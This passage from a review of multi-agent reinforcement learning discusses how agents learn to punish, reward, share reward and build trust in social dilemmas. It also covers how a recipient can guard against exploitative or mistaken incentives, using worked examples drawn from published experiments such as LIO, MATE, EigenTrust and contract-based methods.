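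*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines peer evaluation with LIO's idea of learning what to reward. Each agent plays a dilemma with its four neighbours in a network, then assigns each of them a reputation, which becomes part of that neighbour's reward. It adjusts its rule for assigning reputations based on the rewards that follow after policies change. Agents therefore learn to give good reputations for behaviour that benefits them, and an agent that misjudges what benefits it will pass the error on to all four neighbours.

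### Learning what the group punishes

Agents that punish must decide what deserves punishment, and they can learn this from one another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave every agent a public record of every time one agent could have fired a punishing beam at another. The record included what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicted whether the group would punish an agent in a given scene.

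An agent then receives an internal bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that others would, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier predicts they wouldn't. The beam freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for 25 steps and lowers its reward by 10.

In the main game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. No agent prefers blue. Planting takes time away from eating, so agents also have a reason to let others do it. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

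Over 20 runs, agents with classifiers planted an average of more than half the field in one colour and earned more than agents without them, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They didn't punish noticeably more often, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. Agents with classifiers also did better in a second game, in which they had to clean up the same one of two kinds of pollution.

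Some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the bonuses then made everyone enforce it. If an ordinary berry is worth 1, a berry from an all-red field is worth 1.5 on average, because half the agents get 2 from it, while a berry from an all-blue field is worth 1. The group still gains from agreeing on blue, but it gets a third less than it would from the same number of berries in an all-red field.

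The classifiers in such a group are right by their own standard. Vinitsky and colleagues define a transgression as whatever the group has punished in the past, so a classifier is accurate if it predicts punishment well. Accuracy also rises partly because the bonuses lead agents to punish as their classifiers predict. An agent that checked its judgement against the group's would find it confirmed just as readily whether the field was blue or red.

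The classifiers also had a problem similar to the forgetting in LIO's apple picker. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stop training their classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the pollution game, returns rose sharply but soon fell. They don't know why, but offer two explanations. Agents that still fired at random may have hit cooperators, which taught the classifiers to recommend punishing them. Or the group may have eliminated a bad behaviour so thoroughly that the classifiers saw no more examples of it and forgot that it deserved punishment. Freezing a classifier prevents both problems, but also leaves its earlier mistakes uncorrected.

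### A pointless rule that helped

Agents can enforce a rule without knowing what it is for. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the rules and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey them. In each 1,000-step episode, eight agents from a population of 12 looked for berries. Eating a berry normally gave a reward of 4. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to receive a reward of only 1 per berry.

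The experiment had three versions. One had no rules. In another, eating a pink berry gave an agent a mark that only the others could see. In the last, eating a harmless berry also produced the mark, which added a pointless taboo to the useful one.

When an agent punished an unmarked agent, the punisher lost 20 and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, it still lost 35, but the punisher gained 15. The group therefore had a net loss of 20 even when the punishment was deserved, so it could gain only if punishment changed what agents ate.

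Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the poison took effect too long after they ate it. Where the pink berry was taboo, the loss of 35 usually came sooner, and they learned to avoid it. After the early stages of training, groups with a rule earned more than groups without one, even counting all the reward lost through punishment.

In the middle of training, the groups with the additional pointless taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that these groups earned significantly more than those with only the useful rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth isn't significant after correcting for the ten tests. Their explanation is that agents with two forbidden berries break the rules more often at first, so others get more practice and learn sooner how to find and punish a marked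 agent. That skill is the same for either rule, and swift punishment makes both rules easier to learn.

To check this, the researchers took agents out of the game at various stages and put each in an empty room with a single marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless rule punished the marked agent more readily. Across 15 populations that had only the useful rule, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

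This is somewhat reassuring for a recipient that can't tell good judgement from bad, but it depends on a favourable set-up. The experimenters chose the rules, made sure one of them was useful and rewarded agents for enforcing both. The pointless taboo helped because agents learned a skill from it that they could apply to the useful rule. With only the taboo, the group would have lost 20 for every punishment without avoiding any poison.

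### Punishing those who cooperate

People sometimes punish those who help their group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 16 participant pools around the world. Players could contribute to a shared project and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players in some pools punished high contributors about as much as low ones, while those in other pools punished almost only low contributors. Where punishment of high contributors was strong enough, the option to punish did not increase cooperation. Some players may have punished high contributors in revenge for earlier punishment rather than through mistaken judgement, but an agent that learned from these punishments would be equally misled.

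*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public goods game that can be used to work out how much such errors matter. Each of five players keeps 1 or contributes it. The game triples the contributions and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own 1 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector δ, contributing is worthwhile when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

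This assumes that punishers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each fines a defector with probability *q* and a contributor with probability *f*. The advantage of contributing becomes

0.6 − 1 + 4δ(*q* − *f*)

and the fine has to exceed 0.1/(*q* − *f*). If punishers catch 90 per cent of defectors but also fine 40 per cent of contributors, the fine must be above 0.2. If they fine both equally often, as in the pools that punished high and low contributors alike, no fine is large enough. And if they fine contributors more often, a larger fine only makes defecting more attractive.

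Tang and colleagues therefore have each agent learn to recognise defection before it starts to punish. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward, and an added term keeps the network from settling on one action too early. An action counts as defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, and the fine grows with that probability. In the public goods game, a player that contributed only 0.2 was fined 70 per cent of the maximum.

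To find out how much the judgement matters, they replaced the trained network with a random one and left everything else alone. These are the groups' total environment rewards, without fines or the costs of punishing:

| Game | Trained judgement | Random judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Hunting stags | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

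These totals leave out the fines, so the losses reflect only what the agents did. Agents with random judgement had the same power to punish and were just as honest.

The other part of the method adapts how often an agent punishes. If a fined agent defects as much as before, the punisher treats the past fines as ineffective and becomes less likely to fine that agent again. This made almost no difference when agents using the method met one another, since they soon stopped defecting. Against a scripted agent that always defected, it greatly reduced what the punisher wasted on fines. The adaptation also lets a recipient escape punishment by ignoring it for long enough. That would protect a wrongly accused agent as well as a persistent defector, provided it could withstand the fines until then.

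The trained judgement is also biased. The judge identifies defection by the harm done to it, so it can blame a rival that did nothing wrong, such as one that picked an apple the judge was about to pick. In Tang and colleagues' four games, what hurt the judge mostly hurt the group too. They acknowledge that these games are simple and that they haven't studied how punishment would combine with rewards.

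### When every giver makes the same mistake

Asking several givers guards against one giver's bad judgement, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose nine givers judge whether an action was good, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. But suppose that in half of all cases the nine rely on the same clue, such as an agent's colour, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent in the other half. The majority is then right only 89 per cent of the time, and even a thousand givers wouldn't raise that above 90 per cent.

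A unanimous verdict can then deserve less weight than a split one. In this example, a unanimous verdict is right about 82 per cent of the time, because it often means that all nine givers followed the same clue. A split of seven to two is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because it can only come from givers that judged separately.

Everitt and colleagues' rule of following the majority works only if the number of corrupt sources is limited, and a shared error corrupts all of them at once. Learning agents easily come to share errors. Vinitsky and colleagues reward their agents for agreeing with the group, so by the end of training, 16 punishments for planting red may be no better evidence against it than the accident that first made blue common. *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* models a population in which some players learn from their own payoffs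 and others conform. Conformists would increase the number of punishers but add little evidence that a punishment is deserved. People may also conform when they punish. Rules about when to punish differ between societies, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies whether people learn these rules by watching others punish and then apply them to new violations.

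In the extreme case, agents agree completely and learn nothing useful. Tang and colleagues also tested a method that rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. They used the two-player Coin Game, in which an agent earns 1 for taking any coin and the other loses 2 if the coin is its colour. Both agents ended up punishing every action, collecting their bonuses for punishing and never learning to pick up coins. Any scheme that scores judges by comparing their verdicts, such as peer prediction, has to avoid rewarding this kind of agreement.

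A recipient's own environment reward could expose a shared error. If an agent in a blue field got to eat some red berries, it would learn from the reward that they are worth twice as much to it. But in the experiment of Köster and colleagues, agents without rules had only environment reward to go by, and they kept eating the poison. A recipient there that ignored the group's punishments would have escaped the pointless taboo but also lost the benefit of the useful one.

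## What a recipient can do to protect itself

A recipient that ignores all incentives is left with whatever outcome it can get without them, which in a social dilemma is often poor. Any better defence has to let the recipient respond to incentives while limiting the harm they can do. Most defences researchers have tried or proposed also make it harder for an honest giver to reward cooperation.

### Refusing an incentive

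Chelărescu gave LIO agents an extra action, reject-reward, which they could take alongside an ordinary move to discard any incentives other agents sent at that step. The giver still lost the amount it sent, so he hoped givers would learn to offer at least what the recipient gave up by cooperating.

He tested this in the version of the Escape Room where the door is worth 1.1 and a LIO agent had kept pulling the lever without being rewarded. The new action ended both the exploitation and the cooperation. Both agents stayed in the middle of the room and finished at 0.

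The game left little room for any other result, because a fair payment has to lie between 1 and 1.1. Suppose the recipient refuses a share ρ of the payments while it is still exploring. An offer of *c* costs the giver *c* but is worth only (1 − ρ)*c* to the recipient on average, so a fair deal needs

(1 − ρ)*c* ≥ 1 and *c* ≤ 1.1

Both conditions can hold only if ρ is at most 1/11. A recipient that begins by refusing half of all payments would need an offer of 2, nearly twice what the giver earns when the door opens. If the giver earned the usual 10, it could pay 2 and still keep 8, so refusal might do much less damage. Chelărescu doesn't report a test of this case.

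The agents also probably didn't learn to use refusal as a defence. The agent at the lever had lost out because the payments stopped, and it can't refuse a payment that nobody sends. When a payment does arrive, refusing it lowers the recipient's return in that episode. Any benefit comes many updates later, when the recipient has avoided a habit of working unpaid, and ordinary learning rules don't credit the refusal with that. More likely, random refusals weakened the incentives so much that neither agent ever learned to pull the lever.

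Chelărescu compares the agent he wants to a worker who goes on strike when the wages stop, but reject-reward only lets an agent refuse rewards, not withhold work.

He proposed a better rule for future work. Just as a LIO giver works out how a payment will change the recipient's next policy, the recipient would work out how accepting it would change its own. In its simplest form, such a recipient would accept an incentive if

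return after an update with the incentive ≥ return after an update without it

The recipient's decisions depend largely on what it counts as return. If it counts only environment reward, it will refuse every incentive to pull the lever, because pulling always reduces that reward by 1. If it also counts incentives, it has to predict whether they will continue, and a rule that looks one update ahead would accept an incentive that stops a hundred updates later. The giver and the recipient would also each model the other's learning, which made pairs of LOLA agents unstable.

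Neither form of refusal would have helped the apple picker in Cleanup, which lost by paying too much.

### Limiting the size of incentives

A cap works without any judgement on the recipient's part. Suppose that *k* givers can each send between 0 and *m* at every step of an episode of T steps. As before, π₀ is the policy with the highest environment return and π₁ the one with the highest total. Since the recipient prefers π₁ only if the extra incentives make up for the lost environment return,

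E(π₀) − E(π₁) ≤ I(π₁) − I(π₀) ≤ *kmT*

ignoring discounting. The cap therefore limits how much environment return incentives can persuade a recipient to give up, as long as it finds its best policy. One giver with a limit of 0.9 can never make pulling the lever worthwhile. With a limit of 2 it can, but it can also get the recipient to stand in a corner, if that costs less than 2. The bound also grows with the number of givers, so ten of them with a limit of 2 can together buy a sacrifice of 20 per step.

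A cap would have only partly protected against the robot in *PIMbot* that sent a reward of 50 whatever its partner did. Suppose again that an episode can last five steps and that leaving ends the flow of rewards. With a cap of 2, a robot at the open door gets 12 for leaving at once and 10 for standing still, so it leaves. But a robot that pulls the lever and lets its partner out gets −1 + 2 = 1, and it would get 10 for doing nothing, so it still has a reason to stay.

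A cap low enough to prevent all harm would also prevent cooperation, since cooperation itself requires the recipient to give something up. It is more useful to work out how much reward the agents must exchange before cooperation is worthwhile.

### How much reward agents have to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a measure for this. Their agents don't pay for particular actions. Before the game starts, they commit to passing on a fixed share of whatever they earn. If each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* and divides the rest equally among the others, agent *i* ends up with

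R′ᵢ = *s*Rᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · (sum of the other agents' returns)

The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate. It ranges from 1/*n*, where all agents have the same interest in the total reward, to 1, where they don't need to share any reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, if the partner cooperates, cooperating gives −1 and defecting gives −3(1 − *s*). If the partner defects, cooperating gives −3*s* and defecting gives −2. Cooperation is better in both cases when *s* is below 2/3, so each agent has to give away more than a third of its reward.

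Larger games have too many policies for this, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They first trained agents that kept all their own reward, adding players one at a time, and then lowered in stages the share each agent kept. This test is deliberately hard because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the highest total reached at any share.

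These are the average totals over five runs in two games with seven agents, one a version of Harvest and the other a version of Cleanup:

| Share each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

To be sure of escaping selfish habits, agents had to give away around 70 per cent of what they earned. The estimated share they could keep was 29 to 33 per cent in Commons Harvest and 25 to 29 per cent in Clean Up. Agents that started without such habits also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more, though they took longer.

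These shares don't translate directly into a cap on incentives, because a payment that a giver makes only for cleaning can be much smaller than a share of everything it earns. But the shares do suggest that in such games a recipient can't expect to cooperate while staying nearly independent of the others. The 2023 paper also reports games with many players in which agents have to share almost all their reward.

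A fixed share also protects a recipient because no agent has to judge who deserves what. No agent can reward another for standing in a corner, or withdraw the reward once the other has formed a habit. In one recording from Clean Up, an agent that had learned to clean full-time picked no apples and lived on its share of the others'. If six pickers collected 4,600 apples between them, and every agent kept a quarter of its own and split the rest equally among the others, the cleaner would get 575 and each picker would get about 671 on average. This split is far more even than the +100 and −60 that Chelărescu's LIO agents ended with.

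The arrangement depends on a commitment that agents can't break, and it doesn't help when a game yields too little to share. In the Escape Room with a reward of 1.1 at the door, both agents avoid a loss only if each keeps between about 48 and 52 per cent of its own reward.

Sharing rewards also fails to help when the problem isn't a conflict of interest. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, agents earned more for themselves in the long run by eating mushrooms that also rewarded the others. Agents trained from the start in the full group of five didn't discover this, and sharing rewards didn't improve on what agents learned when players were added gradually. A designer who measures a game this way may find that it needs no incentive channel.

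### Combining several givers

When several agents reward the same recipient, LIO adds up the incentives. If five givers send 1, 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 50, the sum is 54.1, and more than nine tenths of it comes from one giver. The median, or middle value, is 1, and it would still be 1 if the giver of 1.2 also sent 50. Only a majority of the givers can push the median outside the range of the honest rewards.

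But the median treats the five incentives as measurements of the same thing, which they often aren't. Suppose that only one of five givers benefits from clean water, and it offers 2 to an agent that gives up 1 by cleaning it. The others gain nothing from clean water, so they send 0. The median of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 is 0, so the recipient doesn't clean, although cleaning would have left both it and the giver better off. For the recipient to clean, at least three givers would have to offer more than 1 each, even though the single offer of 2 would have covered its loss.

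If a recipient uses the median of the rewards it is offered, a LIO giver might never learn to give rewards. The giver increases a reward only if a slightly larger one would have changed the recipient's update, and only the giver offering the median reward has that effect.

Other rules fall somewhere in between:

| How the recipient combines incentives | 1, 1, 1.2, 0.9, 50 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
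| Sum | 54.1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, with each giver capped at 2 | 6.1 | 2 |
| Largest, with each giver capped at 2 | 2 | 2 |

A hostile giver can make the other givers' incentives ineffective under the last rule, even though that rule looks best in the table. Suppose the hostile giver sends 2 whatever the recipient does, while an honest giver sends 1.2 for pulling the lever. If the recipient takes only the largest incentive, it gets 2 − 1 = 1 for pulling and 2 for staying put, so the honest giver's incentive has no effect. If it adds the two, it gets 2 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.2 for pulling and 2 for staying put, so it pulls. The capped sum is safer here, provided that an agent can't pose as several givers and get a separate allowance for each. An agent with enough false identities can also control the median, since six false givers outnumber five honest ones.

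### Answering back

In LIO and in gifting, a recipient can respond to an incentive only by changing its behaviour, which takes many updates. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) introduces MATE, a method that lets the recipient respond immediately. Agents exchange tokens of a fixed size *x* after every step.

Each agent first checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected. In the better of two versions, it judges this by its long-run expectations as well as its immediate reward, much as the agents of Hostallero and colleagues do. If the step went well enough, the agent sends each neighbour a token worth *x* as thanks.

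Each neighbour then asks whether the step, with that token included, went at least as well as it had expected. If so, it returns +*x*. If not, the token was too little to make up for what happened, and it returns −*x*, which lowers the sender's reward. The agent learns from

environment reward + largest token received + lowest answer received

Suppose that two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma expect −1.5 per round and the token is worth 1. If both cooperate, both are satisfied with −1, both send a token and both accept, so each ends with −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector is pleased with its 0 and sends a token. The cooperator has −3 + 1 = −2, which is less than it expected, so it answers with −1. If both defect, neither sends anything:

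| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −2 |
| Agent defects | −1 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better than defecting by 2 against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. Altmann and colleagues give the general condition that the token must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for cooperating against a defector. With the payoffs here, the smallest sufficient token is 1.

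MATE did well in tests where no agent cheated. Phan and colleagues ran it 20 times in each game. Its better version matched LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma and beat LIO in the Coin Game and in Harvest with 12 agents. The other version, in which agents compare each reward with their past average, ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, the better version reached mutual cooperation more than 87 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while zero-sum gifting ended in mutual defection.

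The penalty affects only agents that send tokens and learn from the answers. An agent that defects and sends no tokens still gets its full payoff of 0, while the cooperator beside it gets −3. Phan and colleagues tested this weakness by putting one defector into each group. They used three versions of the defector: one took no part in the exchange, one sent no tokens but kept those it received, and one sent tokens but ignored the answers.

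In Harvest with 12 agents, none of the defectors noticeably reduced the total reward or how equally the agents shared it. Agents there exchange tokens only with those they can see, so one defector affects few others. In the Coin Game with four agents, where all agents exchange tokens with each other, all three defectors lowered the group's total reward. The defector that took no part in the exchange did the most harm, but its group still did better than plain learners.

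These results are encouraging for the group but are weaker evidence about the individual recipient. In the Coin Game, the researchers report the group's total and how often agents took coins of their own colour, but not what the defector gained or what its neighbours lost. No defector lied either, for example by thanking the others regardless of what they had done. Since a recipient counts only the largest token, such an agent's thanks would override everyone else's.

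The method was more robust to lost messages. In Harvest, it still worked when as many as 40 per cent of attempts to send or receive a message failed, with a sharp drop only at 80 per cent. In the Coin Game, however, cooperation already fell at a failure rate of 10 per cent.

A token of the wrong size did more harm than a defector. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) tested tokens worth 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a longer version of the work. In the four-player Coin Game, only a token of 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often learned to "bribe" all the others to move away and then collected the coins alone. Phan and colleagues suspect that LIO also led to this strategy in the two-player game, where one agent seems to have taken most of the coins while rewarding the other for staying away.

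In Harvest, when tokens were worth 4, standing together and exchanging tokens was more attractive than picking apples. The agents that kept picking were mostly those with no neighbours in sight, and they picked greedily.

A sender loses little by offering such bribes, because MATE, like LIO, doesn't deduct the token from the sender's reward. MATE does limit the damage by counting only the largest token and the lowest answer instead of adding them all up. Whatever its neighbours do, a recipient's reward can't rise by more than 2*x* or fall by more than *x*. Phan and colleagues also chose this rule so that one neighbour's dissatisfaction would count in full, however satisfied the others were.

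Someone still has to choose the token in advance, and all agents have to value it equally. A later method, *MEDIATE* (2024), aims to remove the need for that advance choice. But no choice of token stops an agent from rewarding the wrong neighbours, because when things go well it rewards all of them, including those that did not contribute.

### Keeping a record of who can be trusted

An agent that deals with the same givers repeatedly can give more weight to those that have treated it well. It can also ask other agents about givers it hasn't met, but then it has to decide whose opinions to believe.

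EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, answers this by letting trust determine the weight of a rating. Each member *i* counts its satisfactory dealings with member *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to 0 and divides by the total, so that its ratings *c*ᵢⱼ of all the others add up to 1. This prevents a member from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores. The trust that the whole network places in *j* is then

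*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ

A member is trustworthy if trustworthy members rate it highly. The definition is circular, but the network can start with equal trust for everyone and recalculate until the values settle.

Suppose that A, B and C have mostly had good dealings with one another, while D has a good record only with C and gives all its praise to A:

| Member | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Rating of D | Trust in the member |
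|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.06 |

In a simple average, D's opinion would count for a quarter. Here it counts for about 6 per cent, because few members trust D.

Collusion can make the calculation fail. If D and a new member E rated only each other, trust would keep flowing to them from C and never flow back, until the pair held all of it. A network can prevent this by always reserving some weight for members it knows to be honest, but someone has to choose those members.

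A recipient could multiply each incentive by its trust score for the giver, from 0 to 1. This would penalize a giver that stops providing incentives, because the recipient can observe that. It would protect less against false rewards, because a recipient can't inspect a reward of 2 to see whether it is worth anything, as someone can open a downloaded file to see whether it is genuine. The recipient would need a second measure of what rewards are worth, and its trust scores would be only as good as that measure.

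Newcomers are also hard to judge because they have no record. Suppose a recipient gives an unknown giver's incentives half weight. In the Escape Room, an honest newcomer that offers the maximum of 2 then changes the recipient's reward by only 1, which just cancels the penalty for pulling the lever. With any less trust, the two can't cooperate, so the newcomer can't build a record by rewarding lever pulls. But if the recipient trusts newcomers fully, a giver with a bad record can come back under a new name. The more easily agents can change identity, the less a recipient can safely trust any newcomer, including honest ones.

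A giver can also earn trust in order to abuse it. EigenTrust's way of counting gives the same score to a giver that has rewarded properly 100 times and then cheated 60 times as to one that has rewarded properly 40 times and never cheated. A long good record therefore allows a long run of cheating, much as running totals kept some no-regret learners working after their rewards had stopped. A recipient could give recent dealings more weight, but an honest giver would then lose its standing faster after a mistake or a lost message.

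### Trust as part of the learner

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, built trust into the learning agent itself. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning, doesn't require agents to recognise one another or exchange ratings. Each agent has a trust value T between −1 and 1, which changes after every step by

ΔT = α · support − β · dissatisfaction + γ(T̄ − T)

Support is high when the step went well for the agent, and dissatisfaction is high when the agent was harmed or treated unfairly. T̄ is a long-term average of trust, and α, β and γ set the strength of each term. The agent relies on what it has learned when trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable. Otherwise it explores, and it explores more when its trust fluctuates a lot.

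The upper limit on trust helps against agents that behave well and then start behaving badly. If β is 0.1, γ is 0 and trust has reached 1, five steps of complete dissatisfaction reduce it to 0.5, whether the good behavior before them lasted 50 steps or 5,000. A long memory slows the response a little. With γ at 0.1 and the long-term average still near 1, the same drop takes seven steps.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a tower of four floors. A platform with four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent may take up to two, so greedy agents at the top leave nothing for those below. The agents change floors at random after every round. With trust, the group succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, while two standard learning methods never cooperated reliably. When the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the success rate fell to almost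 zero and took about 3,000 episodes to pass 90 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also entered the method in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with games of 500 rounds, where some opponents cooperated at first and then defected. The trusting agent had the highest success rate of all the strategies. Success meant averaging more than 2.5 points per round, when mutual cooperation scores 3. They report that the agent lost some early rounds to defectors and then stopped cooperating.

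The success rate is weak evidence that a strategy protects an agent. No strategy can average more than 1 against an opponent that always defects, so every strategy counts as failing that match, however much it loses. The measure also doesn't show how much the agent lost after an opponent started defecting.

None of these tests included an incentive channel, and adding one would raise a problem. The agent bases its trust on how well things go for it, including the rewards it receives. If incentives counted as support, a giver could gain trust through the same incentives that the trust is supposed to guard against. To prevent this, the agent would have to judge support by environment reward alone, but then it would register only a loss of 1 when a giver honestly rewarded it for pulling the lever. Because the agent trusts its situation rather than particular givers, one cheat would also make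 it warier of all of them.

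## Contracts, mediators and agreed prices

A recipient that keeps trust scores or refuses suspicious incentives has to judge its givers, and it can misjudge them. It would have less to judge if something other than the giver guaranteed that every promised incentive arrived, but it would then have to trust the enforcer instead of the giver.

### A promise that costs nothing to keep

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outsider that wants to influence how others play a game. The outsider can only promise the players payments of zero or more that depend on what they do, and the players are sure that it will pay. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anybody.

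In one of their examples, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast server to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing a server halves these rewards. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward:

| | Agent 2 uses the fast server | Agent 2 uses the slow server |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the fast server | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses the slow server | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

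To keep the agents on different servers, the outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does (13 instead of 4, or 6 instead of 2). Agent 2 does better on the slow server whatever agent 1 does (4 instead of 3, or 12 instead of 6). Agent 1 therefore chooses the fast server and agent 2 the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing because the agents never choose the same server.

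If neither agent believes the promises, they are back in the original game, where each wants the server the other doesn't choose but doesn't know which that will be. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each picks the fast server 80 per cent of the time. They then collide in 68 per cent of rounds and average 3.6 each, less than either would get if they separated. Both pick the fast server in 64 per cent of rounds, and each time the outsider would owe agent 1 its 10, whereas it would owe nothing if the agents believed the promises.

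Learners like those in the Escape Room respond only to rewards they have already received, so the outsider would have to pay the 10 often enough for agent 1 to learn from it.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also work out the lowest price at which an outsider can bring about a particular outcome *z*:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here Uᵢ(z) is player *i*'s reward at the target, and Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) is its reward if it alone switches to action *x*. The price is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. It is zero exactly when the target is already an equilibrium, as in the two-server example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the outsider must pay 2 per round for mutual cooperation. In the two-player Escape Room, the price is 1 because only the agent at the lever would gain by leaving its place. A promise that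 the agents believe can select one of several equilibria without any payment, but getting agents out of a social dilemma requires someone to keep paying.

The outsider must also be able to see what the players did, or it can't tell which payments it owes.

### When both players can make binding promises

The players could fund the payments themselves. Jackson and Wilkie studied this in 2005, in a game where the players first make binding promises of payments that depend on what everybody does, and then play. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains that Jackson and Wilkie found two-player games in which the behaviour with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium, even though the promises are binding.

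The Escape Room illustrates how perfectly reliable promises can fail. Two agents, A and B, can get at most 9 in total. If they make their promises at the same time, with no limit on size, A can get almost all of the 9 with two promises. It offers B slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever, and it promises to give B 100 if A does anything except go to the door. The second promise commits A to the door, so B's best choice is to pull the lever for a tiny profit.

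But B can undo A's commitment by promising to return the 100, which costs B nothing because it would only be giving back A's own payment. B can then commit itself to the door and offer A slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever. Whatever the two have promised, at least one of them gets no more than 4.5, and that agent would do better to cancel its partner's promises and claim the door. So although the agents can rely on each other's promises completely, no pair of promises is stable, because the agents use them to compete for the better role.

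This changes if A instead promises the 100 to a third agent, C, should A ever pull the lever. B can no longer cancel the promise by handing the money back, because the money would go to C. To get A to pull the lever, B would have to pay A 101 out of its own reward, which is more than the 10 that a place at the door is worth. A's place at the door is therefore secure, and the pair can earn its 9.

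Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study players whose no-regret learners play for them and pay one another according to rules the players have fixed in advance. They prove that with two players, every equilibrium in these payment rules leaves both at least as well off as they would be without payments. This is again because a player that loses from the payments could cancel them by returning everything it receives and stopping its own. With more than two players, payments between others may harm a player that cannot undo them.

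### Contracts that agents propose and accept

One way to settle a conflict between agents is to let only one of them make an offer. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learners. At the start of an episode, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule that fixes how much reward moves between the agents for each state of the environment and each combination of actions. The transfers always add up to zero, and the contract can include a payment on signing. If any other agent refuses the contract, they all play the original game. If all accept, the system makes the transfers automatically until the episode ends.

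The agents remain free to take any action, and only their rewards change. Their example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as here, with a contract under which a defector pays its partner 1.5. If both defect, the fines cancel. An agent's reward is then:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −1.5 |
| Agent defects | −1.5 | −2 |

Under the contract, each agent gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. Without it, both would defect and get −2, so both have reason to sign. No outsider has to provide any reward, and the agents transfer none to each other once both cooperate.

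Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind lead to the highest total reward in any game that meets certain conditions. The proof starts from what each agent would get if somebody refused. No agent accepts less than that, so the proposer can get at most

highest possible total − sum of what the others would get without a contract

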